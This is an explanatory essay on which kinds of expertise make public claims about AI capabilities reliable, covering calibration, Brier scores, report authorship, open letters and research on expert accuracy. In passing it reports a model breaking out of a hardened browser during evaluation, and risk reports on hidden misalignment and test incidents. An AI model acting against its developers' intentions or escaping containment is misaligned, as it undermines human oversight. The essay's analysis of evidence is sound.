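# Whose Expertise Makes Public Claims About AI Capabilities Reliable?

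## What kinds of AI capability claims are there, and what would make one well calibrated?

An AI capability claim is a public statement about what an AI system can do now or will be able to do by some date. Most of the claims that reach the news concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. They come from the companies that build the models and from academics, government agencies, forecasters and critics of the industry. Legislators, investors and security staff act on these claims, usually without being able to repeat the test or follow the argument themselves. Many instead judge a claim by the speaker's standing, such as a prize, a post at a laboratory, a good forecasting record or a career in virology. How much each of these should count depends on the kind of claim, and a single announcement often contains several kinds.

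A typical case is OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026 while the company was preparing the Astra model for release. OpenAI announced that Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model meets that threshold if it can either find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

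OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, a problem called contamination, so they built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor on this set and in the process found and used two zero-days. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

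Different people would need to check different parts of this. Someone who builds benchmarks could judge whether the 100% means much given the worry about contamination. The programmers who maintain V8 can confirm the two new flaws once they receive the details. People who defend critical systems could judge whether successes against a browser and an operating system amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but they would need to see OpenAI's internal evidence. The company also concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is partly a prediction about what attackers will be able to do.

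Different kinds of capability claim often appear together. In one sentence of *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic credited its new models with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and helping engineers finish "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can check the formalised proof. Physicists have to read the black-hole solutions to check them. No program checks whether the migrations were otherwise infeasible, which is a judgement about what the engineers could have done without the model.

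### Five kinds of claim

A measured score reports how a system did on a set of tasks, and it holds only for the tools, instructions, time and budget the system had. OpenAI noted that its Astra results reflect a restricted programme called Daybreak Blue, and that the default version of the model is configured differently. A score is also less reliable when it comes from few tasks. Suppose a model's true success rate on flaws like those in the V8 set were 80%. With one attempt at each of 20 flaws, it would score below 70% or above 90% about one time in six through luck alone.

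Some discoveries can be checked directly. The Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebraic geometry, concerned maps built from polynomials. It held that if a map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map must undo it. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Fable. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* described the announcement as a very casual post on X. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote out the map in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it.

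A reader with school algebra can check part of this. The map's third coordinate is 2x − 3x²y − x³z, and at the second of those points it equals 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as claimed. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the whole result with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. They confirmed that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the map has no polynomial inverse, so nobody had to take the result on trust from Alpöge, Anthropic or Fable.

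Outsiders cannot check some other discoveries by calculation. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods because publication would help attackers. The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer with a Turing Award, for the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, but not to confirm the weaknesses themselves.

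Claims of discovery also tend to include a statement about their importance. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the cipher AES, and states that neither currently affects any production system. A mathematician might confirm both attacks but still need to ask someone else which systems are in production.

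A threshold judgement uses measurements to decide whether a model has reached a defined level of capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety document released with them, contains two such judgements about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon (a level it calls CB-1). It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not functionally replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon (CB-2).

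The same question came up in November with version 5.2. In the newsletter commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quoted results from Anthropic's exercise with biologists who work on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Of 16 participants, 13 thought they could not have finished the task in 16 hours without the model, yet no report from the exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but objected that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what higher number would have triggered it. Without a known threshold, both figures could be accurate and still not settle whether the model had reached CB-2.

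Forecasts are claims about events that have not happened yet. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the signatories warned that organisations had only months to prepare. They also predicted a growing number of increasingly complicated attacks "in the months ahead", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

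A probability of catastrophe is also a forecast, but it needs separate treatment because there are no past cases to count and the worst outcomes would leave nobody to check the forecast. Some people state it as a percentage, while Anthropic's system card describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, as "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

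### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often claims made with that confidence prove true. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten predictions a 70% chance, about seven should come true. Ten out of ten would suggest too little confidence, and four out of ten too much.

Ten predictions are too few to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, though. If each had an independent 70% chance of coming true, exactly seven would come true only about 27% of the time, and six, seven or eight about 70% of the time. A forecaster who gives 70% to events that actually have a 50% chance would still see seven or more of ten come true about one time in six. Telling a well-calibrated forecaster from this one takes dozens of resolved predictions, and few public figures have made that many checkable predictions about AI.

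Calibration also applies to claims about the present. If a company says it is 90% sure of each of 20 judgements about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, about 18 of them should turn out to be right, provided that someone can eventually establish the truth.

Calibration alone does not show that a forecaster knows much. A person who has learned only that 70% of some class of events come true can say 70% every time and be perfectly calibrated. The usual measure that also rewards telling events apart is the Brier score, after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For a single yes-or-no forecast it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and for a set of N forecasts it is the average:

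Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. (Brier's own version added the terms for both outcomes, so its values are twice as large.)

In the example of ten forecasts at 70%, each of the seven that came true scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the three that failed scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A forecaster who claimed no knowledge and answered 50% every time would score 0.25. One who answered 95% every time would do worse, scoring about 0.27. A forecaster who could tell the events apart, giving 90% to the seven that happened and 10% to the three that did not, would score 0.01.

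The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event's real chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so both exaggeration and false modesty make the score worse on average.

The score is of little use for judging forecasts of catastrophes. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance within ten years, another gives it 10%, and it doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.0001 and 0.01, which both look excellent. But ten years without the disaster is only weak evidence about which forecast was better, since an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times in ten.

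### Why nobody can score a vague claim

The formula needs a number for p and a clear rule for o, and many public claims supply neither. In the open letter of August 2026, for example, almost any year of ordinary growth in cybercrime would fit "a growing number" of attacks, and the "months ahead" could mean three or thirty. A scorable version might give a 60% chance that, by 31 August 2027, an AI-enabled attack confirmed by a named government agency will have shut a US hospital's emergency department for at least a day. That prediction could turn out wrong, and a record of such predictions would show whether events the signatories give a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time.

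Words for probability cause similar trouble. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, recalled in 1964 that a group of colleagues had agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked what odds each had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades the chance of one severe kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". How well these four claims support "very unlikely" depends on the numbers behind the words and on how much the evidence for the claims overlaps.

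On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. By 1 September, it believed that Astra met the threshold. The change is informative, but readers can't measure it, because "cannot rule out" fits a 2% chance as well as a 60% one.

Official warnings about the cryptographic discoveries had the same weakness. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quoted both the US National Security Agency's phrase "significant threat" and British officials' "no immediate threat". The two are compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but neither came with a date or a probability. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how severe the problem was.

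The need for secrecy may justify withholding a method, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a probability, which would help an attacker much less.

### Kinds of expertise

The people who make or endorse these claims commonly have one of several kinds of expertise. Experts in AI research know how developers train models and why the models fail. Domain specialists know the field in which a model is tested, such as virology or number theory, and may know nothing about AI. Measurement experts know how to design a test, how many tasks it needs and how contamination can spoil it. Skilled forecasters turn scattered evidence into probabilities and revise them as news arrives. Superforecasters, the best documented of this last group, have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions.

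Inside access depends more on position than on skill. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, to oversee the framework and recommend safeguards. The group's members can see evidence that no outsider sees. Companies also give some access to outside evaluators, organisations that test their models or review their evidence. For instance, Anthropic said that testing by the evaluator METR was consistent with its own assessment of how far its model could automate AI research.

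One person may hold several of these qualifications, and an audience can easily mistake one for another. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans help explain why by distinguishing contributory from interactional expertise, first in a 2002 paper and later in their book *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field, such as designing gravitational-wave detectors. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently, which a person can acquire through long conversation with specialists without ever doing the work.

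Collins used himself as an example of interactional expertise, having spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists as an observer. In a test published in 2006, he and a physicist from the field answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine other specialists tried to tell which answers came from the physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins.

Collins and Evans considered interactional expertise to be real expertise, and argued that people who manage large scientific projects or review work outside their own specialty rely on it and often judge well. But the test shows that fluent talk is poor evidence that a speaker can do the work. A leading AI researcher who discusses bioweapons may have contributory expertise in machine learning but, at best, interactional expertise in virology. A virologist who discusses the next generation of models may be in the opposite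 position. Neither can necessarily tell how much they are missing in the other's field.

| Kind of claim | Question a checker must answer |
|---|---|
| Measured score | Would the system score about the same on fresh tasks of the same kind, and under what test setup? |
| Checkable discovery | Does the result hold when someone else runs the calculation, the code or the proof? |
| Threshold judgement | What evidence would have changed the verdict, and who has seen the evidence that exists? |
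| Forecast | What exactly must happen, by what date, and with what probability? |
| Probability of catastrophe | What reasoning produced the number, and what could happen in the next few years that would move it? |

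## What does a long list of authors or signatories vouch for?

People named on a public document about AI may have written the text, commented on a draft, supplied one exam question, broadly sympathised with the aims or been nominated by a government. The International AI Safety Report 2026 has one of the longest lists in the field, and its organisers have published enough of their procedure to show why most of the names are there.

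### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report?

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI systems. The second edition of the resulting report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), summarises research on what these systems can do, what risks they pose and how to manage those risks. It is a synthesis, so its writers mostly judged tests that other people had run. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, chaired it.

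The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, described the report as "authored by" more than 100 independent experts. Inside the report, Bengio and colleagues credit over 100 experts with guiding the work and a team of just over 30 with writing it. The version Bengio and colleagues posted for researchers lists 92 authors, who had five different roles:

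| Role | Number of the 92 | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | Oversaw the report and had the last word on its content |
| Writers (leads, core writers and writing group) | 33 | Wrote the text |
| Advisers to the chair | 2 | Helped plan the report, then acted as consultants |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Advised, and reviewed the consolidated draft |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | Gave "technical feedback only" |

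Of the 92 listed authors, 58 were advisers or reviewers. These include most of the famous names, such as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who were all senior advisers. A headline crediting one of the report's findings to Hinton would be wrong.

About 70 people outside the 92 reviewed drafts informally, and 18 companies sent comments, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Civil society groups also reviewed drafts, but five of them (the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI) also employed one of the writers. This makes the review less independent than the number of organisations suggests, though it doesn't make those groups' comments worthless.

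### Who could block a sentence?

The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules that give only the chair, Yoshua Bengio, final authority over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. Outside specialists read early drafts. The panel, the senior advisers, the companies and the civil society groups then read a combined draft, and the writers incorporated comments "where appropriate". The rules date from the first edition, but the government still presented them alongside the panel for the second.

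If panel members disagree, the chair and the secretariat (the administrative staff) try to find a consensus. If they fail, the chair decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and those who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't provide this option for writers or senior advisers.

Most of the named secretariat staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that itself tests AI models, and the rest work at Mila, Bengio's research institute. The secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow, but it has no veto. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had full discretion over the content.

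They also state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government. Being listed is therefore no evidence that a person agrees with a particular sentence. The absence of a footnote is also only weak evidence of agreement. In July 2025, the UK Government's list of panel members for the *International AI Safety Report* included a US nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The final list of 92 authors has no US government nominee, and neither list gives a reason.

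Some of the report's sentences would be hard for anyone to object to. According to one, it is "plausible" that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically. That covers nearly every outcome, so it could never get a bad Brier score. The report also uses more specific scenarios and forecasts from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies.

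### What kinds of expertise did the contributors have?

A job title is an imperfect guide to expertise, but it is the information most readers have. The table below sorts two samples: the 33 writers by the affiliation printed in the report, and the 31 panel members named in July 2025 by job title. Twenty-eight of the 31 stayed on the panel to the end.

| Post | Expertise it suggests | Writers | Panel members |
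|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | Research, in AI or another field | 18 | 6 |
| Think tank or research non-profit | Policy research | 10 | 1 |
| Group that mainly measures or tests AI | Measurement | 2 | 0 |
| Government or international body | Policy and administration | 1 | 20 |
| Company or industry body | Business or engineering | 0 | 3 |
| Independent or unclear | Unknown | 2 | 1 |

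(South Korea's nominee counts as unclear because the list gives the same title for that person as for Nigeria's, apparently by mistake.)

Two thirds of the panel held government or international posts, three of them as chief science advisers. Such people know what governments need from a report and what governments are likely to misread. That knowledge is useful, but it doesn't equip them to judge whether a benchmark score would hold up on new tasks. Some members have relevant knowledge that their titles don't show. Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, is a longstanding AI researcher who helped found the RoboCup robot football competition. The table also undercounts measurement expertise among the academics. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, helped lead a large project for benchmarking language models.

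None of the 33 writers gave a frontier AI company as an affiliation. This avoided an obvious conflict of interest, but it also left the writers dependent on what the companies chose to publish or mention in review. No job in either sample is mainly forecasting.

The list of contributors does not match people to sections. Two of the writers, Richard Moulange and Nicole Wheeler, specialise in biosecurity, and two of the informal reviewers, Jasper Götting and Seth Donoughe, had co-written a virology test for AI models, but a reader cannot tell from the list which of the four wrote or checked the pages on biological weapons.

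### How the climate panel handles comments and confidence

When the UK Government announced the rules for the AI report, it cited as an inspiration the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC's procedure goes further in two ways.

One difference between the IPCC and the AI report is how they handle reviewers' comments. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register to review an IPCC draft. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment. After finishing a report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments. An outsider who doubts a sentence can look up whether anyone objected to it and how the authors replied.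 The rules for the AI report do not require anything similar, so a reader learns that OpenAI or the Royal Society reviewed the draft but not what they said about it.

The IPCC also standardizes how its authors express confidence. Under guidance from 2010, they grade the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then use those grades to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use words with fixed meanings: "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The 2021 report put the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at a "likely" 2.5 to 4°C, with high confidence. Under the AI report's rules, authors should state where experts agree and acknowledge where and why they disagree, but the rules set no scale.

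A fixed scale does not make the judgements right. It makes them possible to compare and, for some findings, to score later.

Governments also have a power over IPCC reports that they lack over the AI report. Delegates approve each IPCC report's Summary for Policymakers line by line and by consensus, so a few determined delegations can hold up a sentence. In Berlin in 2014, governments removed figures that sorted emissions by countries' income from the summary, though the figures remained in the underlying report. Governments cannot easily disown a summary they have approved, which gives it unusual political standing. But their objections may have nothing to do with the evidence. Letting a single chair make the final decision avoids that problem, but readers then have to trust the chair's judgement about which objections were sound.

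### Panels, exams and definitions

AI100 is a Stanford University project to study AI over a hundred years. According to AI100, a standing committee frames a set of questions and every five years recruits a study panel of researchers to answer the same set. Committee members therefore vouch for the choice of questions and panelists, while the panel vouches for the findings. Stanford HAI's *AI100* event page names Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, as leader of the panel behind the third report, due for release in November 2026. Because the questions recur, readers can also compare each new panel's answers with those of earlier panels.

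Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark released in January 2025, has a much longer list of authors. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, offered co-authorship to people whose questions they accepted, and prizes for the best questions. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to the 2,500-question exam, an average of two or three questions each. A contributor with a doctorate in organic chemistry can vouch for a question in that field, but had little chance to check the other 99.9% of the exam and may have no view on whether the exam as a whole measures anything important.

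*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has 33 authors and proposes a way to define and measure artificial general intelligence. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of an educated adult. Its measure is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities drawn from a century of research on intelligence tests. The paper divides intelligence into ten areas, each worth 10% of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%.

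The authors include Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Bengio and Marcus differ on a lot, so their agreement suggests that people from rival camps could accept the definition. Their agreement is weaker evidence for the 57% figure, which depends on questions about mental testing, such as whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in a machine and whether the ten areas should count equally. Only one of the 33 authors, Kevin McGrew, lists an institute for psychometrics (the science of mental measurement) as an affiliation.

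The second question makes a large difference. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. If general intelligence requires all ten abilities, then the lowest score should decide the result, and GPT-5 would get 0% instead of the 57% it gets from averaging. An expert in training neural networks has no special authority on which rule is better.

The same people also appear on several lists. Bengio chaired the safety report and co-wrote the AGI definition, and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto worked on both. Adding up the names would count them twice, which is a separate problem from how much statistical evidence [many agreeing experts](#) provide.

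### What a signature on an open letter means

People who sign an open letter usually cannot change its text, so each has to decide whether it is close enough to their own views. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It gathered more than 50,000 signatures within two months. In *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early expert signatories why they had signed. The answers suggest that signatories' views can match a letter's text only loosely.

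They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

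They signed mostly for the effects they hoped the letter would have. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was very small and self-selected. About three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. The study can't show what share of the 50,000 disagreed with the text, but it does show that a well-informed expert may sign a letter containing claims they reject.

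"Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of AI companies, appeared on 28 July 2026. In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

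*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the launch-day list posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), lists 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, together about three quarters of the total. In total, 267 people signed anonymously, and only 70 left a public comment. The list opens with the chief scientists of several companies and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A recruiter, a content producer and an account executive appear further down. Many people gave no job title, or only "Member of Technical Staff", which could describe someone who measures how fast AI is automating research or someone who maintains a website.

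The best reason to take the list seriously is that some signatories have seen evidence that no outsider has. But the statement doesn't specify what they have seen, and people can request tools without any particular belief about when they will be needed. The campaign also wasn't wholly separate from the signatories' employers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said only that AI development may "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

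The list is good evidence that many employees, including very senior ones, want the option of slowing down. It is much weaker evidence about what AI can do, or will do by some date.

### An error that 23 authors missed

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 November 2025, presents the first results of LEAP, a monthly survey that collects forecasts about AI from 339 experts. Its 23 authors have unusually relevant skills. They include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters, and Matthew Salganik, a sociologist known for his work on survey methods.

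One survey question described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. The report stated that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. But experts had been asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. A footnote described their answers in a third way, as the probability that panelists would choose the rapid scenario.

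A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress, a the share of panelists the expert expects to choose "rapid" if it happens, and b the share if it does not. The expected share is then:

s = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 68% of panelists to choose it if it happens and 18% if it does not. That expert's answer is 0.10 × 0.68 + 0.90 × 0.18 = 0.23, or 23%. A second expert who gives it a 40% chance but expects shares of 50% and 5% also answers 23% (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.05). The survey did not ask for these expected shares, so nobody can work out from the 23% how likely either expert thinks rapid progress is.

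Yarrow Bouchard, a reader on the discussion site Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem within days. Bouchard first pointed out that the report had dropped the words "best matching", and Connacher Murphy, its first author, agreed to restore them. Murphy initially defended presenting the answers as probabilities. Bouchard then argued that they were not probabilities, and another forum writer, who posts as titotal, raised the argument with Murphy and a co-author, Ezra Karger. By 2 December the authors had corrected the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the rapid scenario fits best.

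The researchers asked the question this way so that they could score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. They also pointed out that the report's main findings were based on many other questions, and titotal agreed that the error did not overturn those findings.

But new wording could not correct the answers already given. One superforecaster admitted to answering the simpler question about the world, and nobody knows how many others did the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in a later wave, LEAP asked panelists to predict when artificial general intelligence would arrive.

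Tetlock's and Salganik's names were good evidence that the project had access to people who understand forecasts and surveys, but not that any of the 23 had compared the sentence in the summary with the question in the appendix. Finding the mistake took careful reading and some persistence, but did not depend on a reputation in AI. Bouchard also needed the full question, which the authors had printed in the appendix. He could not have made the same objection to a company's unpublished safety assessment, however many people had signed it.

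## What has research on expert panels found about eminence, agreement and accuracy?

A reader who cannot check a claim might assume that the most respected people in a field are the most accurate, and that a hundred of them are more reliable than ten. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly in fields other than AI, by asking experts questions with known answers.

### Does status predict accuracy?

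Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010 for *Expert Status and Performance* (2011). The 123 experts who gave answers worked in medicine, epidemiology, animal and plant health, ecology and related fields. Some were near-beginners with modest training, while others had decades of experience and more than 200 publications.

Participants first described their training, experience and current role. In some workshops, each person spoke for only about a minute. Everyone then privately rated themselves and each of the others from 0 to 10 on how well that person would do on test questions about the workshop's topic. A person's status was the average rating the others gave them.

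Each group then answered between five and ten factual questions, which the organisers drew from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. For each question, participants gave the lowest realistic value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the range contained the truth. They answered alone, saw everyone's answers, discussed the differences with a facilitator and answered again in private. (In two workshops, half of the participants saw the other answers but did not discuss them.)

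Participants largely agreed on who the experts were. Within each workshop, people's ratings of themselves correlated with their colleagues' ratings of them at between 0.68 and 0.94, even where most participants were strangers. The ratings also rose with years of experience, but they poorly predicted who would answer accurately. The table shows the correlation between status and error, so a negative number means higher-status people gave more accurate answers.

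| Workshop | Experts compared | First answers | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | −0.37 | −0.33 |

None of these correlations was statistically significant, but the workshops were small, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.44 to be significant. The average correlation across all six workshops, weighted by size, was about −0.18 in both rounds. Higher-status experts were therefore slightly more accurate, but status accounted for only about 3% of the variation in error. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) cites this study among others as evidence that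 credentials and accuracy are typically uncorrelated, a slightly stronger claim than these numbers support.

The study also compared experts only with other experts. Burgman and colleagues accept that experts generally beat laypeople on facts within their own field. The equivalent in AI would be comparing a Turing Award winner with an ordinary AI researcher, which would not measure how either compares with a member of the public.

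Average accuracy improved after discussion in all six workshops. The group's average answer was usually about as good as, or better than, its highest-status member's. This comparison favoured the groups because it used their answers from after the discussion but the highest-status member's answers from before it. Even so, the highest-status person did slightly better than the group in the risk analysis workshop.

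Burgman later described a similar result from a forecasting project for US intelligence agencies. He told Holland (2015), in *When experts get it spectacularly wrong*, that five research groups had worked independently and all found that experience, publications and status did not predict accuracy. The only useful predictor was how well a person had previously done on similar questions.

### Tetlock's political experts

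The workshop questions had answers that somebody already knew, but many claims about AI concern the future. Philip Tetlock's best-known early study tested forecasts. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he followed 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for 20 years, ending in 2003, and asked them about events inside and outside their fields. The Journal of Accountancy put the total at 82,361 forecasts.

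In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Jason Collins summarises the method and results of Tetlock's 2005 book. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, roughly maintaining or gaining strength at the next election. Experts rated the likelihood of each outcome, and Tetlock scored their calibration and their discrimination, which is how well they separated events that happened from those that did not.

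The experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome an equal chance. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, a result that popular accounts often leave out. But they lost to simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue, and lost by more to statistical models. Neither extra years of experience nor answering questions in their own field made them more accurate.

The experts were also overconfident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock said that events experts were 90% confident of happened about 70% of the time. Such forecasts would have an average Brier score of (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time.

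Public fame was an even worse guide to accuracy than status among colleagues. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes a review by Louis Menand, who reported Tetlock's finding that better-known and more frequently quoted experts tended to be less reliable. Tetlock's explanation is that the media select for confidence. A television producer will probably prefer an expert who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia to one who lists reasons on both sides and expects little change. If the media select AI experts the same way, the ones the public hears most often will be more confident than their colleagues but no more accurate.

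Experts' style of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their background did. Tetlock called people who explained everything through one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many smaller ideas foxes. The foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. But foxes did worse when Tetlock asked experts to assign probabilities to many detailed scenarios about whether Canada would break up. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average total was 1.58 overall and 2.09 among foxes. Vivid, detailed scenarios about AI could mislead open-minded experts in the same way.

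The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's test was too hard on the experts. The questions left out easy cases and offered only plausible outcomes, which helped anyone who guessed. Experts might have done far better than guessers if the questions had included implausible outcomes, such as GDP growing by a million per cent. Jason Collins accepts the point but thinks the simple trend rules are the fairer comparison, and the experts predicted less accurately than those rules too.

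### When does experience produce skill?

Some experts are very accurate. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists disagreed about expertise largely because they had studied different jobs. Those who admired experts had studied fields such as physics, while the sceptics had studied fields such as clinical psychology. Shanteau found evidence of skill in experts including astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges, chess masters and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience.

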